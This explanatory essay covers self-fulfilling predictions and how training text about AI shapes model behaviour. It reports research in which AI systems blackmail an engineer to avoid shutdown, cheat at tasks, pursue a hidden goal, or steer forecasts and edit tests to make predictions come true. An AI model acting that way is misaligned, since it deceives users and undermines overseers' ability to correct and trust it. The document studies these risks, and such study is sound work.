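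Predicting that something will be popular can also make it more popular. In an experiment by Salganik and Watts, listeners were more likely to download a song from a website if they believed other users liked it. A recommendation system that predicts what people will like and displays those items prominently could similarly raise its own success rate.

An operation for angina, a pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, became an accidental example of a self-fulfilling prediction. Surgeons once reported impressive results, but later trials with sham surgery showed that the operation had no physical benefit. Patients had felt better because they expected to. The sham operations also relieved pain, but less than the original surgery had when enthusiastic surgeons performed it. People in experiments often suspect a trick, so Biggs treats experimental results as a lower limit on the effect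 of belief.

These experiments show that false or arbitrary beliefs can cause the events that seem to confirm them, but they tested people's beliefs, not the output of a predictive model. Bank runs are harder to test because nobody can spread rumours about real banks at random. Economic historians instead check whether a bank's failure could have been predicted from its finances and outside shocks. If not, they treat self-fulfilling panic as a plausible explanation, although the bank may have had a weakness that the records missed.

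### Harm that makes a medical model look accurate

The most precise results on predictive models in medicine come from proofs and simulations, which establish what can happen but not how often it does. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts two hospital examples. A model that predicts death can make its forecasts come true if doctors withdraw treatment because of them, while a model that predicts readmission can make its forecasts wrong if the patients at highest risk receive extra care that keeps them out of hospital.

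van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when a harmful model will appear to succeed. In their hypothetical example, a medical centre has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them, because of the side effects. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and then treats only the patients with the better forecasts. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited.

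A hypothetical example shows the effect on the model's measured accuracy. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and that radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumours. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a more favourable forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| Policy | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
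|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only those with good forecasts | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, but the model appears to have become better at distinguishing survivors from those who die. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen without unusual assumptions. If doctors used to treat everyone, the treatment helps every group at least a little, and doctors now give it only to patients with good forecasts, the AUC will stay the same or rise. They also simulated a range of treatment effects, and in some harmful cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They used no patient data, and their proofs cover only a simple setting in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

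If doctors use a model to direct treatment to high-risk patients and the treatment works, those patients will do better than the model predicted, and its AUC may fall. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

A calibration check, which compares forecast probabilities with observed frequencies, would at first reveal the harm in the radiotherapy example. The model forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but after deployment only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed no treatment decision that mattered. But if the centre retrained the model on the new data, the model would forecast 20% and the centre would go on withholding treatment. The forecast would then be correct and the model performatively stable, but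 it would still harm patients.

A forecast can also do harm without changing any outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how it came about. If doctors withhold treatment because they expect a patient to die, and the patient would have died anyway, the forecast did not cause the death. But the death gives them no evidence about whether the treatment works, and they will never get any if they withhold it from every similar patient.

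Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that monitoring a model's accuracy is not enough, although American and European regulators' guidance on medical AI concentrates on it. Accuracy does not measure the effect of using the model, so they recommend trials that randomly give some caregivers access to it and compare their patients' average outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

### Learning from people who respond

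A further difficulty is that a model often changes the people it learns from before it is used on everyone else. In job placement, for example, some public employment services forecast which job seekers are likely to remain unemployed for a long time and give them priority for training. If the training works, these people find work sooner and the forecasts turn out wrong. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask what a service could learn by testing such a model in one region, such as Bavaria, before using it throughout Germany.

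The usual theory of learning from samples assumes that the test region resembles the country apart from chance differences. Here both may respond to the model, possibly in different ways. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicts, while the wider population does the opposite. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how much larger the model's error could be in the population than in the sample. These limits depend partly on what share of people respond. They become looser as the service assigns more people to training, so the service can be less sure how its model will perform elsewhere. As an illustration, the researchers calculated the limits with German employment records from 1975 to 2017, which contain more than 60 million rows. They didn't run a field trial, so the results don't measure how much the forecasts changed anyone's chance of finding work.

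## Whether a reward for accuracy is a reward for steering the world

Once a forecast affects the event it predicts, a strictly proper scoring rule rewards steering as well as accuracy. In the earlier example with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p, the only fixed point, and so the only honest forecast, is 0.40. But the forecast with the best expected Brier score is 0.35.

### How a dishonest forecast gets the better score

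The squared loss is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. The expected loss is therefore

L(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = p² + f(p)(1 − 2p).

Substituting f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p gives L(p) = 0.5p² − 0.35p + 0.3. Its slope is p − 0.35, so the loss is lowest at p = 0.35. After that forecast, the event happens with probability 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.3875. The forecast is 3.75 percentage points too low, but its expected loss is 0.23875, lower than the honest forecast's 0.24. Under the log loss, the loss-minimizing forecast is about 0.354.

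The same loss can be split into inaccuracy and unpredictability:

L(p) = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The squared term is zero for an honest forecast. The other term is the loss that even an honest forecaster can't avoid, because the event is uncertain. It is largest when the chance of the event is 1/2 and falls to zero as the chance approaches 0 or 1. Lowering the forecast from 0.40 to 0.35 adds 0.0014 to the squared term but takes 0.0027 off the other term, so the total loss falls.

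The score doesn't depend on whether the event is good or bad. Honest forecasts of 1% and 99% both have an expected loss of about 0.01, so a near-certain bank run scores as well as near-certain calm. In the newspaper example, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% were all honest, a forecast of 100% gets the best Brier score, with a run following 94.6% of the time and an expected loss of 0.054. The best reassuring forecast is about 3%, with an expected loss of 0.078.

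This conflict is the normal case. A small misreport adds very little inaccuracy, because squaring a small error makes it much smaller, while the gain in predictability is roughly proportional to the misreport. In the first example, lowering the honest forecast by one point adds 0.00006 to the inaccuracy and takes 0.0005 off the unpredictability. The gain disappears only if the chance is exactly 1/2 or small changes to the forecast don't affect it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. If the response f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is honest with probability zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, reached a similar result in a simple model with two outcomes, where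 reporting the true probability can maximize expected reward only if that probability is 0, 1/2 or 1, however large the penalty for a detected misreport.

As influence grows, the best-scoring forecast becomes less accurate, then more accurate. Influence is the number of percentage points the true chance moves when the forecast moves by one. In the table, influence varies while 40% remains the only honest forecast.

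| Influence | Best-scoring forecast | True chance afterwards | Error in points | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.25 | 35% | 38.75% | 3.75 | 0.239 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 32% | 12 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 20% | 20 | 0.200 |
| 0.75 | 0% | 10% | 10 | 0.100 |
| 0.95 | 0% | 2% | 2 | 0.020 |

The forecast in the last row is off by only two points and would pass most accuracy checks. But it reduced the chance of the event to 2%, when the honest forecast would have left it at 40%. A small forecasting error therefore doesn't rule out that the forecaster influenced the event.

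### What a better scoring rule can fix

Oesterheld and colleagues also limit how dishonest the best-scoring forecast can be. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast p. With two outcomes, the error is at most

influence × |G′(p)| / G″(p).

The numerator is how quickly an honest forecast's score improves as the event becomes more or less likely, and the denominator is how sharply the rule penalizes misreports. For the Brier score, the ratio is the distance between the forecast and 1/2, so the error can never exceed half the influence. In the first example, the error is 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, exactly as found above.

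The limit is looser with more outcomes, but the errors remain. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes and measured error as the straight-line distance between two lists of probabilities. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 from the true probabilities and 0.15 from the honest forecast.

By the formula, the error is small if the rule's ratio is small everywhere. An exponential rule, with G′(p) = e^(kp), has a ratio of 1/k, so for two outcomes, a designer who knows an upper limit on the influence can make the error as small as they like by choosing a large enough k. However, keeping the error within one percentage point when the influence is 1 requires a k of 100, and the penalty for a given misreport is then about 17 million times as large when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A model trained with such a rule might learn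 almost nothing about events near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially.

An exponential rule also gives honest forecasts better scores when the event is more likely, so a forecaster that could honestly give several forecasts still has a reason to choose between them. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, the forecaster would favour 90% over 10%. The designer could reverse the rule, but would first have to decide which outcome is better. One attraction of a system that only predicts is that the designer doesn't have to make that decision.

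Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the smallest error any rule can guarantee shrinks no faster than the influence. This matters for language models because each of their forecasts assigns probabilities to many thousands of possible next tokens.

### A forecast that withholds care

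Sometimes, as with the traffic forecasts, no forecast matches the probability that results from making it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) uses the example of an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% brings the risk down to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%.

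The outcome for these patients depends on how the hospital trains its forecasting model. If it trains the model once, on records from before the rule, the model will forecast 90% and every patient will get extra care. If it refits the model to each new batch of patients, the forecast will alternate between 90% and 20%. If it instead updates the model by gradient descent in small steps, the forecast will keep crossing the 70% threshold. With the squared loss, each death raises the forecast and each survival lowers it. These changes cancel out on average when about 29% of patients get extra care.

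A forecaster that chose the best-scoring number would report exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering care. Its expected loss would be 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.13. Just above 70%, the expected loss would jump to 0.41.

| How the hospital gets its forecast | Forecast | Patients given extra care | Deaths | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training once on old records | 90% | All | 20% | 0.65 |
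| Complete refitting each round | 90%, then 20% | Half | 55% | 0.62 |
| Small gradient steps | About 70% | About 29% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Choosing the best score | Exactly 70% | None | 90% | 0.13 |

Scores improve down the table as more patients die. The model with the worst score is the most useful because it predicts what would happen without the care that its forecast triggers.

The hospital could ask for two forecasts, one for each treatment, and score only the forecast for the treatment it gives. The incentive would remain. If the forecaster honestly answers 90% and 20%, patients get extra care and its expected loss is 0.16. If it claims that extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds the care. The forecaster's accurate figure of 90% then earns a loss of only 0.09, and its false claim never faces a test. (Hudson's remedy is to score competing forecasters against each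 other.)

### What gradient descent leaves out

All of this concerns which forecast scores best, and training need not find that forecast. The slope of the expected loss shows why:

L′(p) = 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The accuracy term, 2(p − f(p)), is the change in loss from moving the forecast while the event's chance stays fixed. The rest is the influence term, which is the change in loss because the event's chance moves too. Ordinary gradient descent treats the recorded outcome as a fixed number, so it calculates only the accuracy term. That term is zero when p = f(p), meaning the forecast equals the event's chance.

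At a forecast of 0.35 in the first example, the accuracy term is −0.075 and the influence term is +0.075. The two cancel, so a method that follows both leaves the forecast where it is. Ordinary gradient descent uses only the accuracy term and raises the forecast towards 0.40. It therefore removes steering that has arisen by accident, even when the training data come from the period after publication. Similarly, if part of a network worsens today's forecast to make tomorrow's easier, today's loss produces a gradient against that part, and tomorrow's benefit produces no gradient in its favour.

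Training a model to predict accurately does not necessarily teach it to choose whichever self-fulfilling forecast is easiest to get right, even if the model is very capable. Suppose a program publishes one prediction at a time, either A or B, drawn from a model's probabilities, and whatever it publishes comes true. If the model gives A a probability of 70%, A will happen 70% of the time, and the new data will match the model's probabilities. Even if events after B are much easier to predict in detail, training does not favor raising B's probability.

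The result changes if one prophecy is less reliable. Suppose that B always comes true after the program publishes it, but A comes true only 99% of the time, with B happening otherwise. Each round of retraining then multiplies A's share by 0.99, so it falls from 70% to about 26% after 100 rounds and below 1% after 500. The only honest forecast in this case is that A never happens, and retraining moves the model toward it without rewarding steering. Ordinary training can therefore still make the world more predictable, but only because publishing honest forecasts has that effect.

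### How the influence term can get in

Hudson identifies four ways a model could come to exploit its influence even if nobody trains it with gradients that account for how its forecasts affect the world. It may learn to search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or markets may select among finished models. A model may generalise from past data in an unwelcome way once its forecasts have effects. Or developers may use a training method other than gradient descent on prediction errors.

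Reinforcement learning is an example of such a method. Suppose a developer lets a model publish forecasts, waits for the events and reinforces the forecasts that earned the best scores. Those scores reflect the public's response to the forecasts, so on average the updates follow both terms. In the first example, they would lead to 0.35. If all the questions were settled before the model answered them, the influence term would be zero and the same method would reward honesty.

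Generalisation is harder to predict because past data contain no cases in which the model's forecast affected the outcome. Hudson and Johannes Treutlein discuss this in a forum post signed Rubi and Johannes. Two models could have the same training loss even if the first reports its estimated probabilities and the second reports whatever maximises its expected score. They would differ only after deployment. Suppose that forecasting 80% would make the probability of an event 80%, and forecasting 30% would make it 30%. The second model would report 80%, because the outcome would then be easier to predict. The first model could report either number, so something else would have to determine which it gives.

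Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect the honest reporter. Both models have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser also has to work out what to report, and this extra step never improves the loss in training. If training favours simpler solutions, it should therefore favour honesty, though this is only a plausibility argument. Rubi and Johannes also discuss a stronger property, consequence-blindness, in which a predictor ignores every effect of its own forecasts. They consider it ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training process that would make it more likely.

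The post also describes models that optimise for more than one forecast at a time. A model that maximises its total accuracy over all the forecasts it will ever make would gain by steering its users towards a rapid stream of easy questions. One that minimises its total error would do best if they stopped asking. A model might also maximise the accuracy that its forecast turns out to have, and so use any later opportunity to make the forecast come true. This matters particularly for agents, because such a model never has the opportunity during training on past data, but an agent that has predicted that a repair will pass its tests has one if it can still edit those tests.

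### Experiments with selection

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection among models could reveal an incentive that has no effect under gradient descent. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data that the system causes. They built tasks so small that a learner would almost certainly exploit its influence over its data if training gave it an incentive to.

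In one task, the learner consisted of two numbers, its guesses for two random quantities. Both quantities averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But if the learner's guess for one of them was above 0.5, the other stopped varying at the next step and became easy to predict. Such a guess raised the immediate squared loss by at least 0.25 but lowered a later loss.

The other task was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step, but cooperating adds a full point to the next step's reward. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agent's training to ignore future rewards, so it passed the test if it defected.

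Ordinary gradient methods passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. The performance measure stayed the same, but learners now often made the false guess or cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Learners that happened to improve their own future data scored better when the program compared them, so it copied them.

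Some learners failed even when they were replaced at every step, which left no time for cooperation to bring them a later reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was responding to a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it is probably now receiving the reward for that earlier move. To test this, they removed selection among learners and used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action. The Q-learning agent also ignored future rewards, yet it mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. This resembles self-delusion, because the agent's estimate mixed what an action causes with what usually accompanies it. However, the agent failed only from a particular starting point, and otherwise always learned to defect.

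The researchers also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people who liked what they saw were more likely to return. Each recommender was a small network trained to predict clicks. When population-based training selected among 20 of them for accuracy, accuracy rose faster, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. At equal accuracy, recommenders trained with selection produced more change than those trained without it only when accuracy was above 60%. Below that level they produced less, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit their influence on users.

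Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through different copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next one to arrive. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the two small tasks, except that cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and replacement at every step. Rotation did not work for the recommender, where the copies became increasingly different.

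These experiments show that changing the training procedure can change behaviour while the measure of success stays the same. They don't show how strong the effect is in practice, because Krueger and colleagues built the influence into every task. Where influence is weak, its effect on the loss may be almost too small for selection to act on. In the first example, the dishonest forecast lowers the expected loss by only 0.00125. A developer comparing it with the honest forecast would need roughly 80,000 independent events per forecast for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. In the intensive-care example, a few dozen patients could be enough to separate a forecast of 70% from one of 90%.

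A later experiment by Hudson put the influence term directly into the gradient. A model forecast the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated user tended to choose the action with the best forecast. Training scored only the forecast for the chosen action and ran the gradient through the user's choice. The model became very accurate about the actions that users chose, but its accuracy over all eight fell sharply after an early rise, and users stopped getting better results. When the forecast for an action was bad, training pushed the model to steer users away from that action, so the forecast was rarely scored and rarely improved. The steering declined when Hudson removed the gradient through the choice. The experiment shows what happens if training follows the influence term, but not whether a developer would include that term by accident.

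### Whether a forecaster must know about its influence

Much of the informal debate has concerned learned search. In 2019 the AI researcher Abram Demski wrote a story about the Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary machine whose forecasts are so good that people act on them, and asked whether it would start making self-fulfilling prophecies. *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019) replied that it would not do so by default, because a learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data. The machine's model of the world might include the Predict-O-Matic without giving it any special role in the machine's calculations.

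John_Maxwell compares this with a stock analyst who believes that a company's shares will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing a column saying so, the analyst realises that it would make investors sell, which would make the forecast false. The analyst then looks for a different column that would still be true after publication. A system that only maps data to forecasts does not need this extra search.

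Critics in the comments made two main objections. The first was that if a model has to predict a world containing itself, it would be simpler for it to use the same machinery to predict the world and to model itself, and it would then in effect recognise itself. The second was that the answer depends on the training. If a training program keeps whatever lowers the loss, and the loss depends on events after a forecast is published, the program will favour models that find self-fulfilling forecasts. John_Maxwell replied that he had in mind gradient descent on a fixed dataset, and that this other kind of training sounded more like reinforcement learning. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which terms of the gradient the training follows.

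A follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, concedes that a forecaster's beliefs about very accurate predictors could produce such prophecies even without self-awareness. For example, a model might believe that the box on a user's desk always gives the self-fulfilling answer that leads people to use the most paper. The user asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The model reasons that this depends on how carefully the user protects them, which depends on what the box says, and that the box will give the lowest answer that can come true. It reports that number, the user gives up on digital storage, and the forecast is correct. The model never recognised the box as itself, and its mistaken theory about the box became true because the model used the theory to make its forecast.

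*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* proposes making this lack of recognition a design goal. In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. A self-unaware oracle would model the world in detail without giving itself or its outputs any special status. It might learn from the news that an AI project was using a certain supercomputer in Mexico without concluding that it was that project. The post argues that such a system would have no motive to deceive or manipulate, because it could not connect its answers with their effects.

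One commenter largely accepted that such an oracle would be safe but objected that nobody knows how to build one, or how to tell in advance whether a system will be self-unaware. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so training for accuracy may produce the knowledge the design must exclude. After this exchange, the post's author withdrew one of the three examples of self-unaware systems.

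Another objection in the discussion of *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* was that evolution has no awareness but still produces organisms that preserve themselves. In reply, the author distinguished systems that preserve themselves only by chance from bacteria, which keep whatever happened to work, and from humans, who can foresee what will work. A self-unaware oracle was supposed to be the first kind of system. A critic replied that selection could still act on whole forecasting projects. Projects that happened to be biased in ways that kept them running would outlast the others, and new projects might copy them.

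Experiments by Krueger and colleagues support the critic. Their learner consisted of two numbers, so it couldn't have a concept of itself, yet selection led it to give up accuracy to influence its own data. A lack of self-knowledge therefore protects against steering that arises from learned search, but not from selection among models.

Keeping a system from learning about itself is also difficult. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a scenario in which the system helps find a cure for cancer and continues to read the internet. Newspapers then run many stories about the oracle in Mexico, so to predict the world the system has to model that oracle, which is itself. It may even read its own source code.

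## Training text that describes the model being trained

Training text about AI systems can affect how a language model acts even if the model doesn't recognise itself in that text. Developers use a prompt or post-training to indicate that the next lines belong to an AI assistant. The model then predicts what the assistant would do, drawing on training text about AI systems, including science fiction about murderous computers, safety researchers' warnings about deception, and accounts of earlier chatbots. A program samples from this prediction, and the sample becomes the assistant's action.

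In the notation for public forecasts, f(p) = p here, as with the program whose published predictions always came true. Depositors could decide for themselves how to respond to a forecast of a bank run, but the model's predictions alone determine what the assistant writes next. A record of the assistant's conduct would therefore match any expectation that came from the corpus.

Alexander Turner, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout, named the harmful version self-fulfilling misalignment in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025). Misalignment here means conduct that conflicts with what developers and users want, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown. Through the same mechanism, descriptions of well-behaved AI could produce well-behaved assistants. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner as calling self-fulfilling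 misalignment "pretty hypothetical".

### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a general version of this idea. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many kinds of character, because predicting a novel or a forum thread requires some representation of the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Each post-training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like, so the model becomes more likely to play a character who would respond to the prompt as the example does.

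This would explain a result called emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also leads it to express a wish to harm people. Suppose the model initially assigns a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious. Suppose also that a malicious programmer introduces a security flaw in half of all tasks, while a well-meaning one does so by accident in one task out of 200. A single example containing a flaw then raises the probability of malice from 1% to 50%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both programmers would have written it, and the probability would have stayed at 1%. In experiments, adding such a request to the training prompts prevents the wider misconduct.

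A model can learn a behavior from descriptions of it, even without examples. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no demonstrations of this.

In another test, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed it with "making paperclips", a standard example in writing about AI takeover. The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, so it probably came from the pretraining corpus. Because the prompt presupposed a secret goal, the completion shows which goal the model associates with a scheming AI and isn't evidence that Claude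 was pursuing one.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. A model might have goals that don't belong to any character it plays. The evidence from inside networks may also make the account look stronger than it is, because concepts retained from pretraining could be easier for researchers to find than concepts the network acquired later.

### Models raised on stories about AI

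Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch on text that differed only in its treatment of AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. It was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in a midtraining stage.

One model trained on the ordinary text. Another trained on the same text after a blocklist removed about 9% of the web documents, and with them most discussion of AI. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their tokens. AI systems facing high-stakes situations behaved badly in one model's synthetic documents and well in the other's. The formats these documents imitated included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction.

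The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model has to design its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 were held out, with no documents written for them. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. In the tests after post-training, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

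| Training text | Before post-training | Before, held-out questions | After post-training | After, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misconduct added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misconduct added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Good conduct added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

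Documents about good conduct had a large effect that carried over to the held-out questions, while documents about misconduct, when spread throughout training, had a small effect that did not.

Guessing would produce a misaligned choice half the time, so the baseline rates of 45% and 51% may reflect guessing rather than an expectation that an AI would misbehave. The model trained on ordinary text also had the strongest tendency to pick an answer because of its position in the list. Tice and colleagues asked each question with the answers in both orders, which keeps this tendency from favouring either answer but pulls the average towards 50%. The tendency may therefore explain part of the gap between the ordinary and filtered models, though not the rates below 10%.

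The clearest evidence of harm comes from adding the documents about misconduct late in training. The model made misaligned choices on 60% of the held-out questions when the documents appeared only in midtraining, and on 68% when they appeared only in a short extra stage at the end. Both rates are well above chance, so a harmful expectation can spread to situations the documents don't describe.

All the models then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by comparisons of better and worse answers. The models trained on text about misconduct late still did worse than the baseline, but the one trained on it throughout now did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They have no clear explanation for why this model's misaligned choices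 had already fallen sharply at the start of midtraining, when the proportion of misconduct in its training text hadn't changed.

The post-training may also have given the good-conduct documents an advantage. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic content, while the test covered deception and power-seeking. Examples closer to the test might have narrowed the gap between the models. However, the team's forum post about *Alignment Pretraining* reports that further fine-tuning on harmless material weakened the effects of post-training, and the models moved back towards their midtraining rates.

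The content of the documents also mattered. The successful ones often described an AI that considered the bad option, rejected it, and explained why. Tice and colleagues also tried classic novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion, but these worked much less well. The successful documents barely changed the models' scores on a test of general personality traits, so they seem to have taught the models how an AI behaves in a certain kind of dilemma more than they improved the models' overall character.

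Questions answered with a single letter can't show whether a model would carry out a long plan, notice an opportunity that nobody had pointed out, or give up after a setback, and models of this size can't do an agent's work anyway. The rate of misconduct per question also doesn't determine the rate per session. If each of 20 decisions carried an independent 9% chance of misconduct, 85% of sessions would include some, but only 9% would if misconduct depended on a character that stayed the same throughout a session. An agent's history could also change the character. On Marks and colleagues' account, one bad act in the context is evidence that the assistant is the sort of character who commits bad acts.

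### Larger models, and agents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents on a more capable model, similar to the company's o4-mini. One copy of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about good conduct, another on the same number about misconduct, and a third on neither. All three then learned mathematics, coding and general reasoning, partly through reinforcement learning, but received no safety training.

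On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. The pattern disappeared on tests less similar to those questions. Seven tests of chat behaviour showed no consistent difference between the good-conduct and misconduct models, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set. In tests of agents, which included opportunities to break rules secretly and coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

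OpenAI suggests that any discussion of misalignment, good or bad, may make the subject more prominent to a model and so help it learn good behaviour later. That would fit the strange recovery of the misconduct model in the earlier study. The documents may also have made the models better at recognising tests. OpenAI added the documents only after ordinary pretraining, and thinks that adding them earlier or using more of them might have had more effect.

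Anthropic got better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of chats without tools. The researchers think that when the model acted as an agent, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned in pretraining about AI in such stories. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, which is what we would expect if the safety training were tied to the Claude character.

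Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have. In one experiment, this training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

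The two companies' results don't directly contradict each other. OpenAI's documents described particular dilemmas, and the training that followed rewarded only ability. Anthropic's documents explained a whole character and its reasons, and the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded harmless behaviour. The blackmail test was also one of the few chat tests on which OpenAI's good-conduct model did better than its misconduct model.

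Anthropic reduced misconduct more by training on conversations than by training on documents. Claude Sonnet 4's average misconduct rate across three scenarios was 22%. Training it on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%, but including good reasoning about the choice in those examples lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas lowered it to about 1%.

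Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models had not fully identified with Claude. A description in the training text can be self-fulfilling only if the model applies it to the role it is playing.

Critics argue that later training will usually override such expectations. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* points out that assistants mostly behave as post-training taught them to, and not like robots in films. The group has an interest in the question because it publishes scenarios about dangerous AI, and others had told it that these might cause what they describe. It discusses an Anthropic experiment in which fake documents saying that Claude often cheats at its tasks made Claude cheat more, but even simple post-training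 of Claude's behaviour removed most of the effect. The group also expects reinforcement learning to increasingly outweigh pretraining as it takes up a larger share of computing power. A commenter replied that a model may still fall back on characters from pretraining when it meets a situation unlike those in post-training. This is essentially what Kutasov and colleagues think happened with the blackmail.

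In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues measured how much contrary evidence it takes to override the documents. They invented a world in which an AI assigns ships to trade routes. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

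The researchers then replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The charter models now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit models chose profit 46% of the time. This isn't surprising if training examples are evidence about a character, because an example of what the assistant itself did in the task is more specific evidence than articles about dispatchers in general.

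In conversation, the charter models showed equal knowledge of the rules with or without the 164 examples, and they stated a preference for rules over profit about equally often. In another experiment, reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks produced models that sometimes quoted the charter in their reasoning but then chose profit. Interviewing such a model would therefore be a poor way to find out how it would behave as an agent.

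Documents were also a weak substitute for examples. When the training examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules, training on documents about all seven raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. These experiments used an invented task, mostly with one training run per condition, and AI companies may have better methods. Together with the blackmail results, the experiments suggest that expectations learned from the corpus matter most in situations that post-training didn't cover. An agent is more likely than a chatbot to encounter such situations because its own actions keep leading it into new ones.

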